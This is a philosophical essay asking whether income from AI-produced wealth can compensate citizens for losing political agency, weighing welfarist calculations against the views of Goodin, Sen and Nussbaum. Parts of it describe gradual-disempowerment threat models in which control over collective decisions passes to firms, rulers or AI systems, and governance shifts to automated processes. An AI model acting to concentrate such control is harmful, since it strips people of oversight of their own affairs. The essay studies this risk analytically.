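# Whether transfers of AI-produced wealth can compensate for lost political agency

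## The exchange of political say for income, and what would count as compensation

Political agency is the power people hold together to influence the decisions that shape their collective life. Citizens of a democracy exercise it when they vote, join a party, strike or protest. A transfer is money or goods given to people without work or payment in return, such as a basic income or a dividend from a public fund. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work, a society could grow very rich while control over its decisions passes to a few people, firms or AI systems. Everyone else might then receive a generous income instead of a say in those decisions.

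Philosophers disagree about whether income could make up for a loss of political say. Welfarists, who judge a state of affairs only by how well off the individuals in it are, can answer that a large enough income could. Others treat income and agency as separate goods, or hold that no benefit, however large, replaces an equal share in making the rules one lives under. Some take a more practical approach and would give people company shares with voting rights instead of money alone. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly people would lose and what it means to compensate for a loss.

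### How wealth and influence could come apart

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. It argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, but more because these institutions cannot run without people. A state needs workers for its economy and its offices, taxpayers to fund it and soldiers to defend it. That need gave rulers a reason to build schools and widen the franchise, and it still gives them a reason not to provoke the public too far. Police officers can refuse orders, so even a dictatorship has to keep its security forces content.

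AI loosens each of these ties. Once machines produce most of the output, the government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and depends less on the skills and goodwill of ordinary citizens. Once software handles surveillance and autonomous weapons do the fighting, it also has less reason to fear that its troops will side with protesters. Firms' dependence on people weakens too. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms have to attend to what people can do and what they want to buy. Without wages, firms have much less reason to do so unless someone redistributes the profits. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that does not, and a state that does so fears falling behind its rivals.

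Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as a partial precedent. These states live on revenue from oil or similar sources, so they rely less on their citizens and heed them less. The precedent is imperfect, since Norway has a great deal of oil money and a thriving democracy. But Norway's democracy already worked well before the oil came, and the argument is about incentives, which good institutions can resist for a long time.

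The same account distinguishes absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and shelter in an economy that no longer caters to them. In relative disempowerment, they stay rich through dividends or a basic income, and crime may fall and public services improve, but they gradually lose influence. Only in the relative case does society have anything to compensate people with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course, with no realistic way of restoring it, and notes that this too could coincide with material prosperity.

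Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and that it shows a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People who feel their influence slipping tend to organise, and conflict has redirected technologies before. The objection is fair but a little harsh, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that the means people would use to resist are themselves weakening. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that redistribution can deal with lost income and politics can deal with the rest, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes that votes will still influence decisions when voters have no other source of power, which is the point in dispute.

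Nobody can say with confidence how likely the separation is. Whether income can compensate for lost political say does not depend on the odds, and the question matters even if the odds are modest, because income is the usual remedy proposed for a world without work.

### What political agency is, and what it is not

A person can be free to choose her job, religion, spouse and town and still lack political agency, because she has no part in making the laws that govern those choices. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes incapacitation from disenfranchisement. People are incapacitated when they lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. Humanity is disenfranchised when it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Because Bales applies this second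 term to the whole species, humanity would remain enfranchised even if a single human dictator made those decisions. The dictator's subjects would still lack political agency, which depends on each citizen having a share in the decisions.

Economic agency is the means to start projects, such as opening a workshop, funding an expedition, or designing a better wheelchair. A large income buys a good deal of it, though perhaps less if a few firms control the most capable machines and decide who may use them. In either case, being able to found a company does not give a person any say over company law.

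People have political agency when a decision would have changed if they and enough others had wanted something different. They can therefore get the policies they want without having political agency. A ruler may happen to share a citizen's taste for low taxes and quiet streets, and she then gets both without having influenced anything. A voter on the losing side of an election does have political agency, because the result would have changed if enough people had voted differently.

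An intermediate case is an AI system that polls the whole population every night and reliably does what most people prefer. Its decisions track what people want, so people have influence of a sort, but whoever controls the system still holds the power, because that influence lasts only as long as they leave the system running that way. Kulveit and colleagues define the alignment of a social system as the degree to which it satisfies what people want. In that sense, a state could be very well aligned with citizens who have no power over it, though Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would stay aligned for long.

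### The standard case

Under the exchange, a citizen who has been living on $50,000 a year receives $150,000 a year for life. She keeps her private liberties, including the freedom to worship, travel, marry, study, trade and complain, but loses all effective say over collective decisions. Her vote, if she still has one, has no effect on them, and neither would a strike, because nobody needs her labour. Her single vote among millions never decided much, but it gave her a share in a power that citizens could use together, and in the exchange they all lose that power at once.

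Whether tripling her income is too much or too little depends on the compensating income, the income that would leave someone exactly as well off as before a loss. Welfarists have ways of calculating this income.

The case assumes that no later government cuts the payments, that inflation does not erode them, and that nobody makes them conditional on good behaviour. Real payments might meet none of these conditions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state distributes AI wealth instead of relying on its citizens' taxes, citizens lose their economic leverage over the state and the state gains leverage over them. Citizens without a political say would have little means of protecting their payments.

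That is a strong practical reason to keep the vote, but a welfarist can accept it too, so it does not help settle what money can replace. If a say matters only as insurance for income and liberties, guaranteeing both leaves little to compensate. The dispute is about any loss that remains once both are guaranteed. Assuming such a guarantee makes the exchange look better than it would be in practice, and anyone applying a favourable verdict to an actual government would have to discount it for that.

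In one variant of the case, elections continue. Parties campaign, turnout is respectable and the winners take office, but the decisions are the same whoever wins. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a democracy could drift into a situation in which politicians ostensibly decide, but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority, but actual power has moved to automated processes that run the same way whether or not people take part. This variant helps to show what someone valued in having a say. A person who valued the campaign evenings and the public recognition of being a voter has lost rather little, while one who valued influence has lost all of it and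 may not know it.

In another variant, the citizen never had a say, because she grew up under an autocracy or was born after the exchange took effect. She receives the $150,000, but strictly speaking she has no loss to be compensated for. This case matters because, if the arrangement lasts, everyone will be in her position within a lifetime.

### Two kinds of compensation

In law, to compensate someone is to give her the full equivalent of what she has lost, and no more. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) examines what such payments can and cannot justify in *Theories of compensation*, first published in 1989. His argument depends on a distinction between two ways in which one thing can be equivalent to another.

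Means-replacing compensation gives people equivalent means to the ends they had before the loss. An artificial leg, for example, lets a man who has lost a leg keep walking to work. Ends-displacing compensation helps people achieve other ends that leave them as well off overall, in their own judgment. Goodin's example is a free Mediterranean cruise for a bereaved person, who may enjoy it even though it doesn't replace anything the dead person did.

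Welfare economists consider the distinction largely unimportant. They represent a person's preferences as a set of curves, each joining bundles of goods between which she is indifferent, and they count her as compensated once she is at any point on her original curve. Goodin accepts that she may be back on that curve, but he objects that someone else has put her at a different point on it, with different goals.

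He does not need to claim that what she lost was beyond price, and he thinks such claims are usually false. If a thing had infinite value, nobody would trade even the smallest part of it for any amount of anything else, and hardly any good is like that. A one-of-a-kind painting can have a price and still have no close substitute, so someone can think money is the wrong kind of payment for a lost vote without thinking that votes are sacred.

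Asking what a political say is for helps show which kind of compensation an income could be. Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, distinguish a means to an end from a constituent, which is part of the end itself. Some Inuit groups hunt caribou for food, and if the herds decline, they can buy other food from shops, but they can't buy a replacement for the hunt as part of what makes their way of life distinct.

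A say in politics can be valuable both as a means and as an end. A citizen may want it because it gets her children's school funded, and on $150,000 a year she can pay for a private one. To that extent the income replaces a means, though it replaces the school funding rather than the say itself, and no private income buys a peace treaty or the repeal of a bad law. She may also want to take part in deciding how her society lives. Only another way of influencing collective decisions could substitute for that, and the exchange excludes every such way by definition. If she could hire lobbyists and get results, she would still have a say. Money that cannot buy influence can only pay for other pursuits, such as travel, study, a garden or long afternoons with her children. These may be excellent, but they are different ends, so income can offer only ends-displacing compensation for the lost say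 itself. Goodin gives a similar example of a disabled man who can no longer climb the stairs to the council meetings he used to attend. A wheelchair ramp would get him to the meetings, which damages would not do.

Public policy already tends to replace like with like. Goodin cites a late-1970s Oxford study of eighteen kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for pain or lost faculties, and the others covered lost earnings and extra expenses. Goodin also notes that we give blind people talking books, but monogamous societies don't let a blind man take two wives, even though it might make him happier. This pattern fits his view but is weak evidence for it, since governments may avoid paying for suffering simply because it is expensive and hard to measure.

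Madock (2021) goes further in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, a paper about islanders whose homeland may vanish under the sea. Madock argues that neither kind of compensation works for some losses, and that offering money for the right to destroy a homeland can add to the harm, because it treats the place as worth its market price. If the same argument applies to politics, the $150,000 would be something of an insult.

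The parallel between losing a homeland and losing a vote is only partly good. The islanders value their homeland because of their history with it, so another island could not replace it. A lost vote could be replaced by another of equal weight, but the income offered in exchange cannot buy one. The worry about insult is harder to dismiss, because a payment can belittle a loss whether or not a substitute exists. People also differ in how much they would lose. Madock concedes that some feel nothing for their homeland, and many citizens never vote and would not miss being able to, so the money would replace very little that they value.

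Compensation is harder to apply to a citizen who never had a say, because it needs a baseline, and the usual one is the position the person held before. Goodin (2010), in *Compensation and redistribution*, argues that compensation standardly restores an earlier distribution, while redistributive justice aims to change it. He allows a weaker sense in which a society compensates people for something they never had, as when it provides a guide dog for someone born blind. The baseline in that case is the norm that most people can see. Someone born into the exchange could appeal to a similar norm while self-governing peoples are still common. Once they are not, she would have to argue that her society owes her a say whether or not anyone has one, which is a claim about justice rather than loss.

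### Three questions that come apart

People who ask whether money could make up for lost political say may be asking whether the recipients end up no worse off, whether paying them makes it permissible to take away their say, or whether the outcome is better than a poorer world in which people still govern themselves. An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to the others.

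Goodin's cases show that being wronged is different from being left worse off. If someone sells your house without asking you and pays you a price you would have accepted, you are no worse off, but he has wronged you. Health officers who quarantine a smallpox patient leave her out of pocket, but they do no wrong and owe her nothing for the lost wages. When the British government was considering a third London airport, a commission asked residents what price would just compensate them for moving away, and eight per cent said that no price would. Goodin suspects that £5 million would in some sense have left even these people better off, and he thinks it might have been right, all things considered, to build the airport anyway. He denies only that a government could tell them they had no grounds for complaint.

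Goodin sorts policies into those a government may carry out without compensating anyone, those it may carry out only if it compensates people, and those it may not carry out even then. His argument alone does not put taking away a people's say in the third group, though it looks like a candidate. He thinks compensation justifies a policy by removing complaints about who gains and who loses. Means-replacing compensation removes them all. Ends-displacing compensation removes the complaint that a person is worse off, but not the complaint that someone has forcibly rearranged her goals, which breaks up the unity of her life and overrides her choices about how to live it. So payment cannot by itself justify the exchange. Some other consideration might, and consent is an obvious candidate, but it raises difficulties about what people know and what they are in a position to refuse.

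Comparing the exchange with a poorer self-governing world changes the baseline, because the citizen's old life, with $50,000 and a vote, may no longer be available. Suppose a country that held back AI to keep its people necessary would fall to $30,000 a head as its rivals pulled ahead. The exchange might then leave her worse off than she was but better off than she would otherwise have been. The comparison also covers people who made no bargain, including those born later, who have nothing taken from them and no earlier position to fall below. Non-welfarists may also have to weigh goods other than individual well-being, such as a people's control over its own affairs.

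It also presupposes that a society must choose between wealth and self-government. If a society could have both the $150,000 and the vote, the exchange would be a bad bargain for its citizens even if the money fully compensated them.

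## The welfarist case that material provision can make up the loss

For a welfarist, money compensates a citizen for losing her say in politics if her life goes at least as well for her on $150,000 without that say as on $50,000 with it. The argument that enough money would compensate her has three premises.

1. Only people's well-being matters in itself.
2. A say in collective decisions matters only through its effects on well-being.
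3. A large enough income, without a say, gives a person at least as much well-being as she had before.

A welfarist can reject the conclusion by denying the premise that having a say matters only through its effects. She can hold that only well-being matters and still think that having a say is part of living well, not just a cause of it.

### Political power as a tool

The philosopher Richard Arneson has long argued that a say in politics is only a means to good outcomes. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) borrows a principle from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, in which a character declares that things belong to the people who are good for them. Applying this to politics, he argues that a person has a right to political power only so far as giving it to her has the best consequences overall. On his view, birth no more entitles ordinary citizens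 to an equal say than it entitles nobles to rule.

Arneson's *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019) illustrates the view with five strangers stuck high on a steep mountain, who have to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers. The two novices demand an equal say over the route because it affects all five equally. Arneson sides with the climbers because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if her taking part makes it worse and seriously harms other people. He thinks the novices would still have no right to a say if the slope were gentler, so that a mistake meant broken bones or a freezing night, and the descent lasted a lifetime, so that the climbers' rule was no longer an emergency measure.

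The mountain case is less like politics than it looks. All five people want to get down alive, and the climbers have a record of doing so. Citizens disagree about goals as well as how to reach them, and Arneson concedes that nobody knows how to build a neutral test for good moral judgment. This makes it hard to know whether the right people are in charge. That is a practical reason for keeping the vote, which Arneson can accept, but it doesn't give the novices a right to vote.

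In *Democracy and equality* (2007), the philosopher Steven Wall attacks the idea that democracy rests on an ideal of political equality. He argues that this ideal has no independent force even in its most plausible forms, which indirectly supports the view that democracy is justified only by its results. People can reject political equality and still think that everyone matters equally. In an essay on Tongdong Bai's book *Against Political Equality*, Wall suggests that Bai's position is compatible with basic moral equality, though not with the ideal of social equality. A welfarist respects moral equality by giving each person's well-being the same weight, whether or not that person votes.

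Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, calls the choice between democracy and epistocracy, a system in which political power depends on knowledge, "purely instrumental". He wrote this in a 2016 post about his book *Against Democracy* for the Page 99 Test blog.

None of these arguments is an endorsement of the exchange. Arneson explicitly supports democracy on instrumental grounds. He also points out that someone can judge regimes by results other than well-being, such as rights, resources or how far people relate as equals. Brennan favours whichever system produces the most just results. So Arneson, Wall and Brennan support the claim that having a political say is a means to other ends, but the claim that only well-being matters needs a separate defence.

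### How much income would be enough

If well-being is all that matters, the right payment is a matter of arithmetic, and the answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. Suppose that her well-being is the natural logarithm of her income, plus a fixed amount *a* if she has a say. Under a logarithm every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so an extra $1,000 does much less for a rich person than for a poor one. Without a say, she is exactly as well off as before when

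ln(new income) = ln(old income) + *a*

Her compensating income is therefore e^*a* times her old income. If *a* is 0.5, a citizen on $50,000 needs about $82,000. The $150,000 in the exchange is enough if *a* is no more than ln 3, or about 1.1. That is a high value to put on a say, because someone with an *a* of 1.1 who had lost her say would give up two-thirds of her income to get it back. If *a* is higher still, some larger income will be enough, because the logarithm of income rises without limit.

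Economists also use formulas in which the benefits of income level off. Let well-being be −1/income, plus *a* for having a say, and set the old income at 1. The citizen is then as well off as before when

−1/(new income) = −1 + *a*

so the income she needs is 1/(1 − *a*). At an *a* of 0.9 that is ten times her old income. Once *a* reaches 1, no income is enough. As her income grows, −1/income gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it, so even unlimited money adds less than one unit of well-being. For a citizen who starts on $50,000, the two formulas give these results:

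| Value of a say (*a*) | Income needed under the logarithm | Income needed under −1/income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $55,000 | $56,000 |
| 0.5 | $82,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.9 | $123,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 | $136,000 | no income is enough |
| 2 | $369,000 | no income is enough |

The two formulas give nearly the same answer when *a* is small, because at her old income an extra 1% is worth about a hundredth of a unit in both. They give completely different answers for large losses. The amounts people will pay for small improvements in their lives are therefore poor evidence of whether any sum could make up a big loss.

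So even a welfarist may find that compensation is impossible. This would be true if there is a limit to how much money can improve a life, and a political say is worth more than whatever improvement money could still bring. She can accept this without giving a say the infinite value that Goodin distrusts. A defender of the exchange could reply that AI would let money buy more, such as cures for diseases that are incurable today. That would raise the limit, but it gives no reason to think that money could improve a life indefinitely.

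The logarithm also means that a given gain in income adds far more well-being for poor people. Going from $2,000 to $50,000 adds 3.2 units, while going from $50,000 to $150,000 adds only 1.1. If *a* is 2 for everyone, a farmer who gives up her political agency and goes from $2,000 to $50,000 is 1.2 units better off. An office worker who gives up hers and goes from $50,000 to $150,000 is 0.9 units worse off, although she gains about twice as many dollars.

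Welfarists can disagree about this pair. Those who simply add up well-being will favour the exchange, since the total rises by 0.3 units, and those who give extra weight to the worse off will favour it more strongly. Others accept a change only if nobody loses, and they will reject this one because the office worker does. Giving her more money would satisfy them too, provided there is enough.

### What a single vote is worth

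One argument for a very small *a* is that a single vote almost never decides an election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that it would, a week before the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for winning the electoral college by the chance that, if it were, the state's vote would be tied. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

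Suppose the better candidate would leave a voter $10,000 better off. At average odds of deciding the election, her vote is worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her, so if she cares only about her own income, she would gain by selling it for a penny.

In *Political Liberty*, Brennan (2012) uses the same reasoning against the common belief that people need the vote to make a government respond to their interests. He also argues that one vote is just as unlikely to turn a bare victory into a mandate, in response to people who say extra votes help a winner claim one. In his Page 99 Test piece, he compares a vote, as protection against hostile fellow citizens, to a bucket in a flood.

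The exchange, however, takes away everyone's vote at once. Suppose 130 million voters each sell their vote for a penny. For $1.3 million, the buyer can install a candidate who leaves each of them $10,000 poorer. Judged by how much her own vote affected her own income, no seller made a mistake, but together they made a terrible deal. A fair price has to cover what each person loses when everyone loses their say, which may be thousands of dollars.

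Brennan draws this distinction himself, asking only whether the rights to vote and run for office are valuable to the person who holds them, not whether they are valuable in the aggregate. He compares them to the freedom to do physics, which is of little use to most people, although everyone gains from living in a society that has it. He writes in the Page 99 Test, "How we vote matters, but how any one of us votes does not." He also leaves out the rights to speak, assemble and form parties, which he classes as civil liberties. Under the exchange, these freedoms no longer influence any decision, so a citizen loses more than the rights whose value Brennan disputes.

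A single vote looks more valuable to a voter who cares about other people. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that in a simple election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The total at stake grows with the population, which roughly offsets the lower chance of deciding the result. On the 2008 odds, if each of 300 million Americans stood to gain $10,000, the vote that was worth a sixtieth of a cent to the voter was worth about $50,000 to all of them together. The proof depends on the race being open. Gelman notes that in California, where one party reliably wins, the chance of a tie is far lower than one divided by the number of voters.

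The tiny odds that a single vote will change the outcome weaken the case for valuing the vote as a personal power, because no voter had much of that power to begin with. But they don't show that *a* is small, because in the exchange *a* has to measure what a citizen gets from living in a society whose members can jointly change its decisions. This depends largely on what such societies do for people.

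### What elections do for people once their income is secure

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever struck an independent democracy with a relatively free press. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rulers seldom go hungry themselves, but those who have to face voters and newspapers have a strong reason to prevent a famine.

Democracy also seems to make countries richer. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They controlled for each country's recent economic history because countries tend to become democratic just after a slump, which distorts simple before-and-after comparisons. They found that 25 years after a lasting move to democracy, GDP per head was about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. Two other methods gave similar or slightly larger effects. Democracy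 likely raised GDP partly through more investment, better schooling and health care, and less unrest.

Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, found the opposite for this century. In their middle estimate, an increase in democracy about the size of the gap between Mexico and Denmark cut annual growth by 2 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, when the average country grew by about 4% a year. They attribute this to lower investment and trade. To separate cause from correlation, they used five historical influences on how democratic countries are today, such as death rates among European settlers and the origins of a country's legal system. The method works only if these influences affected recent growth solely through democracy. Narita and Sudo admit that none of the five is ideal, but expect their biases to point in different directions. That may be optimistic, since all five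 relate to European colonisation or influence. Anything else that held back countries with strong European ties after 2000, such as the 2008 financial crisis, could look like an effect of democracy.

Most other research finds that democracy helps growth. A 2025 review by Tudor, a political scientist at Oxford, found fifteen large global studies from the previous decade. Thirteen reported clear positive effects, and the other two reported positive effects under certain conditions. But she counted only studies that covered at least thirty years, so her tally can't rule out a change since 2000.

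The dispute matters less for the exchange than for countries today. If utility is the logarithm of income, a 20% rise in income adds 0.18 units, about a sixth of what the citizen gains when her income triples. And if better schools and healthier workers explain part of the growth, that part should shrink once machines do most of the work.

Secure payments weaken other instrumental arguments too. Famine usually happens because people can't afford food, and a guaranteed income that keeps up with food prices prevents that, although it won't help if there is no food to buy. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn of a vicious circle in which inequality from AI weakens democracy, which can then no longer limit inequality. Under the exchange, the gap between the citizen and the owners of the machines may keep growing, but her payments keep her out of poverty.

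Christiano (2011), in *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy*, argues instead that democracies normally protect certain urgent human rights and that other regimes reliably fail to. A guaranteed income does nothing to answer this argument. To the extent that the exchange escapes it, it does so only because it also guarantees private liberties.

Some reasons for keeping the vote apply even with both guarantees in place. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* defends democracy as the system that a single group is least likely to capture and run for its own benefit. A ruling group that can't change the payments can still decide where to build airports, which diseases get research money and whether to risk a war. A generous income doesn't protect people from bad decisions about any of these.

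Rulers also make mistakes that someone has to correct. According to Tudor, autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies in every decade since the 1960s, with more of the big accelerations and more of the collapses. The worst errors also kill people, as in China's Great Leap Forward, and a guaranteed income can't compensate someone killed by her government's mistake. But Narita and Sudo estimate that the same step up in democracy led to 350 more Covid-19 deaths per million people in 2020, though they warn that countries may have misreported their deaths.

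A defender of the exchange might say that AI would find errors faster than any election. A nightly poll of the whole population could quickly show that a policy was failing, but it wouldn't let citizens remove a ruler who ignored it. The defender could also assume a ruler who never makes serious mistakes. That is a much stronger assumption than secure payments, because nobody can promise to be right, whereas a ruler can promise to keep paying and citizens can check whether she has.

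A welfarist who takes these risks into account will include them in *a*, and may also include side effects that don't depend on good policy. Arneson suggests that rule by experts might produce better laws than democracy and still leave people with worse lives, because having the vote may encourage public spirit and willingness to cooperate. In that case, *a* could be substantial even if having a say had no value in itself.

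### When a say is part of living well

Welfarists disagree about what well-being is, and so about how much a citizen loses when she loses political agency. Hedonists identify well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain. On their view, a citizen whose elections no longer influence anything loses nothing if she never finds out and the decisions don't get worse. Desire theorists think a life goes well when a person gets what she wants, so if this citizen wants real influence, she has lost something important whether she knows it or not. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life better even for someone who doesn't want them. If political agency is on the list, the citizen loses something even if she has never cared about politics.

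Welfarists also disagree about a person born after the exchange took effect, who has never had a political say and never wanted one. A hedonist or a desire theorist may find nothing that matters missing from her life. An objective-list theorist can say that it lacks something good, and that her contentment doesn't make up for the lack.

Brennan resists the strong claim that a political say belongs on everyone's list of goods. He traces it to Aristotle, who suggested that taking part in politics is essential to a full human life. Brennan challenges it by comparing Bob, who has run for one office after another since he was a boy and for whom the right to run is central to his life, with Amy, who saved up to open a dog-grooming shop. Politics may play no significant role in Amy's life, and Brennan thinks it would be offensive to call her life stunted for that reason.

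If he is right, no single payment suits everyone. Suppose *a* is 0.05 for Amy and 3 for Bob, and both earn $50,000. Under the logarithm, Amy needs an income of about $52,600 to make up her loss, and Bob needs about $1 million. A payment of $150,000 makes Amy much better off and leaves Bob far short of what he needs. A government could pay people according to what they say they have lost, but then everyone would have a reason to overstate their loss.

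Brennan takes the link between having a say and status more seriously. People tend to see the vote as a sign of full membership in a society, and someone without it may feel humiliated. He compares this to a country where people treat a red scarf as a mark of worth and the government gives one to every citizen except gay people. Those left out would have good reason to demand scarves, but it would be better if nobody cared about them, and Brennan thinks the same of political power. But a welfarist has to count people's feelings as they are. If citizens feel humiliated when a few people rule them, that humiliation belongs in *a* for as long as they feel it, even if the attitude is foolish.

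Compensation may still be possible if well-being includes agency. If having a say is one good among many, more of the others can outweigh its loss, and the same formulas apply with a larger *a*. A welfarist could instead hold that nobody can live really well without a say, however much else she has. The well-being of people without a say then has a ceiling that no income can raise, and a citizen who was above it before she lost her say can't return to her earlier level. Sen avoids the question by treating agency and well-being as separate things to value. A welfarist who accepts the ceiling agrees with many of welfarism's critics that money can't make up this citizen's loss, but still regards it as a loss of well-being.

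## The capability view that income and agency are separate goods

People often pursue goals that do nothing for their own well-being. Someone who jumps into a river to save a drowning stranger ends up cold and wet, but she has done what she most wanted to do. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, the published version of his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen argues that we therefore have to consider both a person's well-being and her agency, and that neither can be reduced to the other. Agency in Sen's sense is the pursuit of whatever goals a person has reason to adopt. Political agency is the part that people exercise together over collective decisions.

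Sen also distinguishes what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. In one of his examples, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving eat equally little, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Sen calls the things people actually do and are "functionings" and their real opportunities "capabilities". Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes the two distinctions as a four-fold grid, which can be filled in for the citizen who gives up her say and receives $150,000 a year:

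| | What she achieves | What she is free to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | She eats well, travels and sees more of her children | She can choose among many more comfortable lives |
| Agency | She gives money to causes she cares about | She can fund a clinic but can't help to change a law |

The money helps in every cell, but in the last one she also loses the power to pursue goals that require a collective decision.

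The grid leaves open whether money can compensate her, because two separate goods, like apples and pears, can still be worth trading for each other. Sen has to explain what is valuable about a say in politics, and capability theorists have to explain why more of something else can't make up for losing it.

Sen (1999) argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that democracy has three kinds of value. It has instrumental value because it gets people a hearing for their claims, including those about economic needs. It has intrinsic value because political participation is part of a good human life, so exclusion is "a major deprivation" in itself. It has constructive value because public discussion lets people learn from one another and work out what they value and even what they need. Sen's example is the Indian state of Kerala, where the fertility rate had fallen to 1.7 children per woman by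 the late 1990s, below China's 1.9. Kerala did this without coercion, largely because people debated how large families affected young women's lives.

The exchange guarantees income and private liberties, which covers much of the instrumental value. It provides none of the intrinsic value, which Sen counts as part of well-being as well as of freedom. The constructive value is harder to judge, because citizens are still free to speak and publish and so could go on debating what they need. That debate might decline once it no longer leads to a decision, although scientists and religious communities have kept debates going for centuries without voting.

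### Nussbaum's list

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned Sen's approach into a theory of what governments owe their citizens. *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. The last has a material part, which includes holding property and seeking work on equal terms, and a political part, which she defines as "being able to participate effectively in political choices that govern one's life". Voting in elections that change nothing does not meet this definition, because the participation must be effective.

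Nussbaum holds that a decent society must bring every citizen above an ample threshold in all ten capabilities. A government can't make up for a lack of one by supplying a great deal of another, or by handing out money. She points to constitutional rights, where a citizen whose government violates her religious freedom has a claim even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. In the Civil Service College's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum*, she observes that people can be reasonably well off in wealth and income while deeply lacking in political rights. People who received AI-produced wealth but lost their political agency would fit that description.

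Nussbaum thinks people need only an adequate amount of most material goods, and she doubts that dignity requires everyone to have the same kind of house. But she thinks votes must be equal, because giving women half as many votes as men would insult them no matter how much those votes could achieve.

Nussbaum chooses the items on her list by asking which freedoms are so central that a life without them is not worthy of human dignity. She admits that dignity is a vague idea and can't justify the items on its own. Being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head is also a capability, but no government owes it to anyone. So each item needs its own defence, which has to explain how that item connects with other things people are entitled to.

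Political control is especially closely connected to the other nine capabilities on Nussbaum's list because it gives citizens a share in defining them. Nussbaum leaves the exact thresholds to each nation, and thinks ordinary democratic politics is indispensable in setting them. Under the exchange, citizens would lose this role as well as political control itself, and the rulers would decide how much education or health care counts as enough.

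### How strong the claim is

"Money can't make up for a lost say" may mean that income and political say can't be measured on a common scale, that a minimum of political say takes priority over income, or only that something is still lost when one is traded for the other. These claims have different consequences for whether people should exchange political say for income.

The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. His test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a citizen can't rank her old life, with $50,000 and a vote, against a life with more money and no vote. If the two were equally good, another $1,000 a year would make the second better. If she still can't rank them after that increase, they were not equally good. In that case, there may be no income that compensates her,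 because no amount leaves her exactly as well off as before.

This undermines the welfarist's arithmetic more than the exchange itself. The citizen may be unable to rank the options only when the offer falls within a certain range. An offer of $51,000 might be clearly worse than her old life and $5 million clearly better, with a wide range between them in which offers are neither. Enough money would then make her better off, even though no sum would leave her exactly as well off as before. If $150,000 falls within that range, she makes no mistake whether she accepts or refuses it.

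A loss can be beyond compensation even if it can be compared with money. In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit imagine someone who would not play Russian roulette with a two-chambered gun for any amount of money. He has no trouble comparing his life with money, and he ranks his life higher. Wolff and de Shalit therefore separate the view that all goods fit on one scale from the view that enough of any good can replace any other. In the welfarist formula where the benefits of income level off, all goods fit on one scale, but no amount of income can make up for some losses.

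Nussbaum's threshold supports a firmer conclusion. If a citizen who was above all ten capability thresholds on $50,000 now receives $150,000 but has lost all political control, her society has become richer but less just. Paying her more would not change this, because the money would add to capabilities she already had in sufficient amounts.

The verdict is more complicated for the farmer who lives on $2,000 a year and would receive $50,000. If she now lacks adequate food or medicine, she falls below some thresholds if she keeps her political say and below another if she loses it. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic, meaning that every option wrongs someone, though one option can still be clearly better. In Aeschylus's play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles does a terrible wrong in choosing to kill his brother, but the alternative is the destruction of his city. Nussbaum could therefore accept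 that the exchange leaves the farmer better off and still hold that whoever imposed it wronged her.

She would also ask how to avoid having to choose between income and political agency. Poor parents in India kept their children out of school because they needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala addressed this by introducing flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages. A society that can pay everybody $150,000 can also afford elections, unless sharing power would destroy the wealth.

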